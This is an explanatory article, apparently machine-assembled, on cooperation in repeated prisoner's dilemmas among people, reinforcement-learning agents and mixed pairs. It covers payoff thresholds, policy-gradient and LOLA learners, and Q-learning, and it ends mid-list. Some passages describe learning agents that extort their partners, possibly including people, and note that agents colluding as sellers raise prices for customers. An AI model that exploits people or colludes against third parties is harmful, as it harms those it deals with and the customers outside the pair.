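# Cooperation between people and reinforcement-learning agents in repeated social dilemmas, compared with pairs of agents

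## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the three kinds of pair

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players play many rounds, and in each round both choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers use the game as the simplest model of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if all act selfishly. Examples include two shops that could both keep prices high but are each tempted to undercut the other, and neighbours who share a water supply but would each rather someone else repaired it.

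A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise the reward it collects. Either player in the game can be a person or an agent, so there are three kinds of pair: two people (a human pair), one person and one agent (a mixed pair), and two agents (an agent pair). These pairs may behave differently, since an agent may cooperate with a copy of itself but fail to cooperate with a person, and a person may treat a program differently from another person. A fair comparison needs all three pairs in the same game, but most experiments have observed only one or two of them. Cooperation can also harm people outside the pair. When the two players are sellers, for example, it means higher prices for their customers.

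### One round and many rounds

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had university students play the game below for points worth a little over half a cent each. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had learning algorithms play the same game. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
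|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

The payoffs are T = 50 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 40 for mutual cooperation, P = 25 for mutual defection and S = 12 for cooperating with a defector.

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 50 points by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defecting earns 10 points more in the first case and 13 more in the second, so a player who cares only about points and will never meet this partner again should defect whatever the partner does. If both players reason this way, each gets 25 points, when they could have had 40 by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, since a player who alternates between 50 and 12 averages 31.

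Repetition changes the incentive to defect because the partner can respond. In laboratory experiments, a computer usually decides at random after each round whether the match (one repeated game with one partner, which economists call a "supergame") continues. The chance that it continues is the continuation probability, δ. A match lasts two rounds on average at δ = 0.5, four at 0.75 and twenty at 0.95. When δ is high, a player who gains 10 points by defecting now can lose 15 points in each of many later rounds, provided that the partner reacts to the defection. An algorithm doesn't need a random ending, because its designer can set δ as the weight on future reward, so that a point in the next round counts as δ points now. The two versions are equivalent for a player who cares only about the expected total.

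Uncertainty about when the game ends affects whether players cooperate. If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it, because their choices can't affect any later round. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they should also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. People do not follow this reasoning all the way, but *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, reports that cooperation drops close to zero in the last round of games of known length, with no similar collapse in games with a random ending.

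### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do next, whatever has happened so far. Four strategies come up often, and each bases its next move on at most the moves from the last round.

| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
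| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects from then on. Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise.

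The last three rows differ in only a cell or two, but the differences have large consequences when two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects once by mistake. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, so in each round one cooperates while the other defects. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and then both go back to cooperating. But against a partner who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every second round and gets 12 each time it does.

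A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could earn more by switching while the partner's strategy stays the same. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every δ, whether they are people or programs. If one of them cooperates, that player loses 13 points in that round and does not change what the partner does later. A longer match only adds rounds in which a player could lose 13 points this way. Repetition can therefore make cooperation stable, but it does not make mutual defection less stable.

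Game theorists often also require each strategy to remain the best choice after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. They call a pair of strategies that meets this requirement a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tit-for-tat does not meet it, although people use the strategy a good deal. After a partner's single defection, tit-for-tat calls for retaliation, which starts the alternation between 50 and 12. With these payoffs, a player with δ above 0.36 would earn more by ignoring the defection and returning to 40 a round.

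### How high the continuation probability must be

Whether cooperation pays depends on what the partner would do about a defection. Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout expects R in every round, a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets T in the first round and P ever after, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 10/25 = 0.40.

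No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so below 0.40 no equilibrium can sustain mutual cooperation in this game.

S does not appear in that formula because the calculation assumes that the partner will start by cooperating. Real players cannot be sure of this, and if the partner is a defector, cooperating in the first round loses them 13 points. To account for this risk, economists borrowed a test called risk dominance from the study of coordination games. They suppose that the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, and ask which of the two is the better reply. The expected totals for a whole match are as follows.

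| δ | Player's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Grim trigger | 80 | 37 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | Always defect | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | Grim trigger | 160 | 87 | 123.5 |
| 0.75 | Always defect | 125 | 100 | 112.5 |

At δ = 0.5 cooperation can be an equilibrium, yet opening with it is a bad bet at even odds. At 0.75 it is a good one. The averages are equal at the risk threshold,

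δ* = (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = 23/38 = 0.605.

The same idea can be expressed as a belief about the partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate that a player at δ = 0.5 should cooperate only if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 72%, while at δ = 0.75 a 27% chance is enough.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a threshold of its own. If both players use it and one defects once, that player gains T − R = 10 points immediately. Both then defect for a round, which costs R − P = 15 points compared with cooperating, and after that cooperation resumes. The defection does not pay if

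δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 10/15 = 0.667.

This is higher than the grim-trigger threshold because the punishment lasts only one round, so the player must care more about that round for the threat to deter defection.

### From reward to policy

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "policy" for what game theorists call a strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general setup, in which an agent uses its policy to choose an action, the environment returns an observation, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In the repeated dilemma, the action is to cooperate or defect, the observation is usually what both players did in the last round, and the reward is the payoff from the payoff table.

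The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from a given situation onwards. In the dilemma, defecting always brings the higher reward in the current round, but it can have the lower value, depending on how the partner reacts. The program can learn how the partner reacts only by playing.

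The program starts with an arbitrary policy, plays a round and records the payoff. It then shifts its policy towards moves that were followed by higher total payoffs. It occasionally makes a random move to gather evidence about moves that currently look bad. Some methods, such as Q-learning, keep a running estimate of the value of each move in each situation and pick the move with the higher estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the moves directly. An agent that remembers one round and has stopped making random moves ends up with something close to a row of the strategy table. Leaving aside the first round, there are sixteen possible rows, and the program has to learn which to use from its payoffs.

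An independent learner is an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment and ignores that the partner may be changing too. If the partner is also learning, the agent's evidence about the consequences of cooperating may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

### What an agent brings to a match with a person

In some experiments that pair people with an agent, the agent keeps learning during play, so a person's reactions can change its policy within a match or between matches. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people need only a few rounds or matches to start cooperating, whereas reinforcement-learning algorithms start from scratch and need a large number of rounds. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which leaves these algorithms little time to learn.

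A frozen agent learned its policy earlier and keeps it fixed while researchers test it. It can still respond to its partner's moves. For example, a frozen agent that plays tit-for-tat defects after each defection by its partner. But its policy stays the same however badly it does, so in a mixed pair only the person adapts. Researchers can also freeze both agents in a pair. Kasberger and colleagues let two algorithms learn together, then fixed both policies and measured their cooperation over 1,000 further rounds.

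Other agents' behaviour comes from data about people. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) fitted a model to 168,386 decisions from earlier experiments. One equation uses the payoffs and the rules of the game to estimate the chance that a person cooperates in the first round. A second equation, for later rounds, also uses both players' previous choices and the round number. In games left out of the fitting, the model predicted a person's next move correctly 86% of the time. A program that acted out those predictions would imitate people without pursuing a reward. A reinforcement-learning agent could instead practise against these simulated people and learn whatever earned it the most reward, which could be cooperation or exploitation.

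### How people play with each other

Human pairs are by far the best studied of the three. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 matches each, with a new random partner for every match. The researchers varied R and δ and left the other payoffs as above. The last two columns give the share of choices that were cooperative across all rounds and matches.

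| R | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk threshold | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 18% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 35% | 76% |

Among experienced players, average cooperation rises with both R and δ. With R = 40 it more than triples between δ = 0.5, which lies above the grim-trigger threshold but below the risk threshold, and δ = 0.75, which lies above both. In their first match, however, the students facing R = 40 cooperated less at δ = 0.75 (26% of choices) than at δ = 0.5 (40%). A study that gives each person a single match with an agent observes novices, so experienced human pairs are a poor baseline for it.

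The pattern holds beyond one laboratory. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder pooled 161 sessions with 2,612 people and found an average cooperation rate of 44.1%. The rate was 10.5% in games below the grim-trigger threshold, 18.6% in games between the grim-trigger and risk thresholds, and 53.6% in games above both. Cooperation rises most at the risk threshold, which suggests that uncertainty about the partner holds people back more than the temptation to defect. Even above both thresholds, cooperation is far from complete, and Dal Bó and Fréchette warn in their survey that some games above the risk threshold see very little of it.

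To identify the strategies behind these rates, the survey brings together 17 combinations of payoffs and δ for which researchers had either inferred people's strategies from their moves or asked for them directly. Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together made up the majority in 15 of the 17. Win-stay, lose-shift was never more than a small fraction. One of the two exceptions is the payoff table above with δ = 0.75, where the three strategies covered only 36% of play. *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) used a new method to elicit strategies directly, and the same three again made up the majority.

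Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and concluded that people randomise rather than follow fixed rules. In their account, some people defect with high probability in every round, while cautious and strong cooperators differ in how often they cooperate in the first round but then follow the same kind of probabilistic rule. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let people specify a probability of cooperating after each outcome. Most people included chance in their rules, but about 30% wrote one of the three familiar strategies exactly, another 25% came close, and the rules moved towards those three as the session went on. The disagreement matters for anyone who pairs people with agents, because a true grim-trigger player never cooperates again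 after one defection, while a player who randomises may.

According to the survey, people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons. They cooperate so that the partner will cooperate later, and altruism explains little where cooperation can be an equilibrium. If that carries over to mixed pairs, people should cooperate with a program to the extent that they expect it to respond. The oldest evidence in the survey comes from experiments that Roth and Murnighan published in 1978, in which people played against a preprogrammed strategy that did not learn. They played only one match for each set of conditions, so they had little chance to learn either. First-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ increased from 0.105 to 0.895.

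### Four ways to measure cooperation

Studies report at least four different quantities under the single name "cooperation". Economists often use first-round cooperation, the share of players who open a match by cooperating. The survey uses it for most of its analysis because matches with random endings differ in length, and because every later move depends on the moves before it. First-round cooperation is a good measure of what people expect from a new partner, but it cannot show what happens to the pair afterwards.

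The mutual cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. It can be much lower than the share of individual choices that are cooperative. Two players who each cooperate half the time have a mutual cooperation rate of 50% if they always cooperate in the same rounds, but zero if they take turns. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, 61% of the students' first moves were cooperative, so if partners chose independently, only about 37% of pairs began with both players cooperating.

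Speed is the number of rounds or matches that a pair needs to reach mutual cooperation. People change most from match to match. In the 2011 experiment, first-round cooperation in games above the risk threshold rose from 47% in the earliest matches to 71% in matches that began after about 110 rounds of play. In games below the threshold where cooperation could still be an equilibrium, it fell from 31% to 22%. An agent's speed depends on whether the count includes its training, which may have taken millions of rounds before it was paired with its partner.

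Durability is how long mutual cooperation lasts once it has begun. A pair that cooperates often but in short spells has a high mutual cooperation rate but low durability, and a pair that takes a long time to start cooperating may then never stop. Cooperation in human pairs seems to be durable. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted cooperation in new sessions with a very simple model of what follows the first round. In the model, players who have both just cooperated mostly do so again, players who have both defected mostly go on defecting, and after a mismatch, when only one player cooperated, each cooperates about one time in three. More complicated models predicted no better, and mismatches made up only about 14% of the data.

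Short matches make it hard to observe how long cooperation lasts. Suppose cooperation has a 5% chance of breaking down each round in one kind of pair and a 10% chance in another. If matches never ended, it would last an average of twenty and ten rounds, respectively. But when δ = 0.75, a match has a 25% chance of ending after every round, so in both kinds of pair cooperation would usually last until the match ended. If the number of rounds is instead fixed and known, people tend to defect near the end whoever their partner is, so a breakdown may have nothing to do with the kind of pair.

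## Two policy-gradient agents: why independent learners end in mutual defection

The simplest policy-gradient agent has one adjustable number, its probability of cooperating. It plays a batch of matches, estimates whether cooperating slightly more often would have raised or lowered its total reward, adjusts the probability slightly in the better direction, and repeats the process. An agent that remembers the last round has five such numbers, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how quickly the agent's expected total reward changes as each number increases.

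The agent can estimate these slopes without knowing the payoffs or anything about its partner. A common method, REINFORCE, compares the reward that followed each move with the average reward. Moves followed by more than the average become more likely, and moves followed by less become rarer. (Pairs of Q-learning agents, by contrast, sometimes do learn to cooperate.)

### When cooperating pays

Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. The payoffs are then T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Suppose also that the partner responds only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability p after the player cooperates and with probability q after the player defects.

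Cooperating now costs 1 point. It raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by p − q, and the partner's cooperation is worth 3 points. Since a point in the next round counts as δ points now, cooperating pays only if 3δ(p − q) > 1, or

δ(p − q) > 1/3.

The table applies this to several partners at δ = 0.95.

| Partner | p | q | p − q | Net gain from cooperating once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
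| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Responds slightly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.43 |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgives one defection in three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.85 |

A learner has as much reason to defect against a partner who always cooperates as against one who always defects, because neither partner responds to the learner's moves.

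Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the same condition without discounting: p − q must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. They also show that a gradient learner lowers both its own p and its own q when its partner's p − q is below this threshold, and raises both when it is above.

### What happens to two untrained agents

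Untrained agents usually start with roughly random probabilities, so on average neither responds much to the other, and p − q is close to zero for both. Cooperating therefore loses an agent a point and gains it almost nothing in return. Each agent learns to cooperate less after every outcome, including after its partner's cooperation. This lowers p, the probability that would have rewarded the partner for cooperating.

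Once both agents defect nearly all the time, an agent that learns from its own play rarely sees what follows a cooperative move and gets little practice at responding to one, so it has little of the evidence that could reverse the process. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, where agents make the wrong move once in a thousand rounds, a learner surrounded by defectors lowers q about a thousand times faster than p because it so rarely sees a partner cooperate. Cooperation can recover if p is still high when q reaches its minimum, but if p has already fallen too far, both agents end up always defecting.

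Each agent's partner is also changing its policy. Suppose that both agents in the example start by cooperating in half of all rounds, whatever the other does. Each then averages 1 point a round. If only one of them drops to 25%, its average rises to 1.25, so it correctly estimated that defecting more would help against the partner's current policy. But the partner makes the same calculation and also drops to 25%, which lowers the first agent's average by 0.75. Both now average 0.5. Each agent keeps making changes that would raise its average against the partner's old policy, and together these changes bring both averages down to zero.

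Researchers call this moving-target problem non-stationarity. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from equilibrium selection, the problem that learning may lead to any of a game's many equilibria. Once two agents reach mutual defection, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, however accurately it estimates its gradient. A proof that learning converges to an equilibrium therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

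Cooperation between gradient learners can also break down because they become too forgiving. Against a reciprocal partner, an agent does best by cooperating unconditionally, so it raises q as well as p. In the example, it becomes more forgiving until p is 1 and q is 2/3. At that point p − q is 1/3 and, without discounting, the partner does equally well by cooperating or defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if a population of equally fast learners in this state becomes slightly more forgiving, it never returns to it. In their simulations, the population went on to universal defection.

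### Results from trained pairs

The experiments described here observed agent pairs only. None included people, so they offer no direct comparison with human pairs or mixed pairs.

A standard demonstration comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The payoffs were T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 point and raised its partner's by 2. With δ = 0.96, a partner's p − q had to exceed 0.52 for cooperation to increase an agent's total discounted reward. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for constant mutual defection. The result was the same whether the agents calculated their gradients exactly or estimated them from play, so noise in the estimates was not the cause.

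Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, made the conditions more favourable to cooperation. They set δ at 0.95, let the agents begin as though both had just cooperated, and varied the temptation to defect. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the temptation was so low that defecting no longer gave a higher payoff even in a single round, so the game was no longer a dilemma. The researchers note that people do learn to cooperate under conditions like these. With a temptation payoff of 1.5, for instance, their game would have a risk threshold of 0.73, well below the δ of 0.95.

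A cooperative starting point doesn't prevent the decline either. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by playing each model against itself. They labelled the moves A and B to keep the models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma. All the models began with average rewards above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it. This fits the condition above, because a habit of cooperating raises p and q together, and training then removes the habit unless the partner makes cooperation more rewarding than defection.

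Independent learners can avoid mutual defection in larger groups. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents, each learning from its average payoff against all the others, with a benefit of twice the cost. When all learned at the same rate, everyone ended up defecting. When the rates ranged from about a twentieth of the average to twice the average, the population settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. The fast learners soon defected, but some slow learners still had a high p after forgiveness had fallen to a low level in all the agents, and this made cooperation worthwhile for the rest. Random noise in the updates also prevented mutual defection in a large population of equally fast learners, but an isolated pair still learned to defect despite the noise.

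### Allowing for the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues' remedy was to have each agent take into account how its own policy affects what the partner learns. They called the method LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' adjustable numbers and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes its policy by

Δθ₁ = α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

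where α is the size of the step and the slope treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent adds a second term:

Δθ₁ = α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is the amount that agent 1 gains or loses if agent 2's policy changes. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the slope that agent 2 will follow in its next update. Their product therefore measures how much agent 1 can gain by changing what agent 2 learns. The constant η is the size of the step that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will take. (If the agents have several adjustable numbers each, the two factors are a vector and a matrix.)

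In the example where cooperating means losing 1 point and giving the other agent 3, agent 2's slope depends on whether agent 1's δ(p − q) exceeds 1/3. Agent 1 gains 3 points whenever agent 2 cooperates, so the added term tends to raise agent 1's p and lower its q. This moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat, even while the ordinary term pushes it to defect.

Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients earned an average of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for constant mutual cooperation. The researchers put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81%, against 20.8% for independent learners. With gradients estimated from play, the average reward was −1.17 and the probability of tit-for-tat was 66.4%. In a separate comparison, the researchers paired a LOLA agent with an independent learner. The table gives the average reward per round for the agent named in each row.

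| | Partner is an independent learner | Partner is a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA, whichever partner it has. But when only one agent uses LOLA, that agent earns more than its partner, which suggests that influencing a partner's learning can become a way of exploiting that partner.

LOLA needs a lot of information about the partner, and in the main experiments each agent could read the other's θ directly. In the Coin Game, agents move around a grid and harm each other by collecting coins of the other's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but the figure fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, also point out that LOLA is inconsistent because it assumes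 that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

Later work supports accounting for the partner's learning but shows that this can be unreliable. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, compared updates with and without a correction for the partner's learning, in 100 runs each. Ordinary policy gradients reached cooperation in 8% of runs. Allowing for the agent's own future learning made no difference to that rate, while allowing for the partner's learning raised it to 32%. Allowing for both raised it to 37%, so most of the improvement came from the correction for the partner's learning. When the researchers replaced the small policies with neural networks, the agents in the prisoner's dilemma went back to defecting.

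Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that requires little enough computation to use with language models. It strengthens moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well recently, and weakens them when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without this adjustment. Two of eight training runs were unstable and ended in greedy play. The method uses the partner's reward information, but only during training.

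### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues tried to explain why awareness of a partner's learning leads to cooperation. Their learning-aware agent plays many matches in a row with the same independent learner, which updates its policy between matches. The agent's network takes the whole history as input, and its training counts rewards from later matches as well as the current one. The agent can therefore learn that its moves in one match change how the partner plays after the partner's next update, without needing access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

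Against independent learners, these agents learned extortion: they made it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate but kept most of the gains. In the example with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, an agent could cooperate 40% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. At δ = 0.95, δ(p − q) is 0.38, just above the threshold, so the partner does best by always cooperating. In the long run, the partner averages 0.2 points a round and the extorting agent 2.6, compared with 2 each under mutual cooperation.

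Two extorting agents became cooperative when trained against each other. The example suggests that this happens because each agent rewards the other's cooperation just enough to give it a higher return than defection, so each one's gradient points towards cooperating more. But the agents first had to learn extortion by training against independent learners. Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with independent learners reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection because none of them could observe a partner learning from one match to the next.

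Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, achieved a similar result without a separate class of independent learners. Their agents use a network whose memory covers every round of the current match. The network's weights stay fixed during the match, but its behaviour changes as evidence about the partner accumulates. This process, called in-context learning, lets an agent adapt within a few dozen rounds instead of over thousands of matches.

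The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and each match lasted 100 rounds. An agent played half its training matches against another learning agent and half against a simple program with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, chosen at random for each match. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned by either a standard policy-gradient method or a new one, in which the network predicts how the match will continue and favours moves with better predicted outcomes. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

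To find out how this happened, the researchers ran the stages separately:

1. They trained an agent against the random programs alone. It learned to work out what kind of program it faced and to switch to the best response during the match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of the way it adapted.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a match, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

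The third stage was less reliable with the standard policy-gradient method. These agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on their random starting point.

In two further tests, the researchers removed parts of the training. Agents trained only against other learning agents ended in mutual defection. For the new method, the researchers had also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so they changed two things at once in that comparison. The standard method had no such initial training, and its agents also defected.

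In the other test, agents still met the random programs, but the researchers told them at the start of each match who their partner was. These agents also ended in mutual defection, even though some of the random programs rewarded cooperation. Meeting reciprocal partners was therefore not enough to make the agents cooperate with each other. They also had to be uncertain about their partner, so that they learned to adapt during the match and could be influenced by each other.

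### Would a human partner supply the missing reciprocity?

If two agents defect because neither rewards cooperation, pairing an agent with a person might solve the problem, since many people punish defection with something close to tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

Experiments with programs in the person's place partly support this idea. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a program that cooperates, punishes a partner's profitable defections for a limited time and then returns to cooperation. When they fixed its policy and trained a selfish learner against it in a version of the Coin Game, the learner came to cooperate. The same kind of learner came to exploit a program that always cooperated. Piche and colleagues report the same contrast in a game about dividing coins. A learner cooperated with a frozen agent trained by Advantage Alignment but exploited a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model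 that was too willing to cooperate. A reciprocal partner can therefore teach a policy-gradient agent to cooperate if the partner's policy stays fixed throughout a long training run.

People may not respond strongly enough to get cooperation started. Suppose an agent and a person have both been defecting, and the agent tries cooperating once. If the person behaves as in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model of human pairs, their chance of cooperating next rises from a low level to about a third. That increase is less than 1/3, so the attempt loses points in the example with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Several cooperative moves in a row might restore mutual cooperation and gain points overall, but an agent that has learned to defect rarely makes several in a row. The agent has more reason to cooperate if the pair is already cooperating, because a defection then lowers the person's chance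 of cooperating from a high level to about a third. These probabilities are rough averages.

The agent must also keep learning while it plays with the person, because a frozen agent that has learned to always defect will keep defecting however the person responds.

Even an agent that keeps learning needs far more matches than a laboratory experiment provides. Foerster and colleagues' agents kept their policies fixed within each match and, when they estimated gradients from play, updated them after batches of 4,000 matches. If all 266 students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment had played their 23 to 77 matches against one shared agent, that agent would have made at most five small updates. Smaller batches would allow more frequent updates but make the gradient estimates noisier. The students would also be learning, and if the agent began by defecting, they would learn to defect before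 it had learned anything from them.

In-context learning removes part of this obstacle because an agent with frozen weights can still respond to a person within a single match. Weis and colleagues' agents acquired that ability over 30 phases of 20,000 matches each, or 60 million rounds, and never played against a person. Partway through training, they opened matches by trying to extort their partner, became more cooperative with other learning agents, and mostly defected against programs that did not play like tit-for-tat. A person who punished defection quickly might get such an agent to cooperate, while a more forgiving person would probably be exploited. The person and the agent would also have less time to learn how the other plays, since even at δ = 0.95 the average laboratory match is only a fifth as long as the matches on which these agents trained.

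## Two Q-learning agents: when they defect and when they learn to cooperate

A policy-gradient agent adjusts its probability of cooperating directly. A Q-learning agent instead estimates what each move is worth, and usually updates only the estimate for the move it has just made. If it stops cooperating, its estimate for cooperating stays the same, and it goes back to cooperating if its estimate for defecting falls below that. Two Q-learning agents can therefore escape mutual defection, but only under some conditions.

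*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) compared Q-learners that differed in how many past rounds they remembered, how they stored their estimates and how long they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat program, but they had more trouble with another Q-learner because its behavior kept changing. Agents with longer memories, lookup tables and longer periods of exploration did best. The results below all come from pairs of agents. Kasberger and colleagues also observed human pairs, but none of these studies paired a person with an agent.

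### The learning rule

An agent that remembers one round needs a table of eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Write Q(s, a) for the entry that estimates the total reward from making move a after outcome s. After each round, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the agent's payoff from the round just played and s′ is that round's outcome. max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries for s′, so it estimates what the agent can earn from the next round onwards. As before, δ is the weight on future reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

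In this example, the payoffs are T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, with δ = 0.75 and α = 0.1. Both agents defected in the last round, and one agent's entries for this outcome are 130 for defecting and 110 for cooperating. Both defect again. The new estimate is 25 + 0.75 × 130 = 122.5, so the entry for defecting moves a tenth of the way from 130 to 122.5 and becomes 129.25. If both defect once more, the new estimate is 121.94 and the entry falls to 128.52. As long as both agents defect, the entry keeps falling towards 25/(1 − 0.75) = 100, the value of permanent mutual defection.

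Agents usually follow the ε-greedy rule, making the move with the higher Q-value with probability 1 − ε and exploring otherwise. In some studies, an exploring agent picks either move at random. In others, it makes the move with the lower Q-value, which doubles the number of deviations for the same ε.

### Which strategies are stable

A strategy is a stable point of learning if two agents using it would keep the same preferred moves however accurate their estimates became. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three strategies are stable in this sense when an agent with one-round memory plays a copy of itself: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

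Tit-for-tat is missing from the list for the same reason that it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After a single defection by a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that cares enough about the future earns more by forgiving than by retaliating. An agent that explores will learn this and stop playing tit-for-tat.

Always defect is stable at every δ, while win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if exploration is rare and δ is above the usual threshold, (T − R)/(R − P). With the payoffs many textbooks use, 5, 3, 1 and 0, that threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Since δ must be below 1, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be stable, but grim trigger can be because its threshold is 0.5.

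### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Bertrand and colleagues asked which of the stable strategies two agents reach. They studied self-play, in which both players use the same Q-table. The example below follows their argument with the payoffs above, δ = 0.75, α = 0.1 and no exploration. The Q-table starts with these values.

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
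| Both defected | 110 | 130 |
| Both cooperated | 140 | 150 |
| Only one player cooperated | 100 | 120 |

Defecting has the higher value in every row, so both players begin with always defect. Learning then goes through three phases.

1. Both players defect round after round, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 130 towards 100. After 44 rounds it drops below 110, the value of cooperating in the same row, and both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
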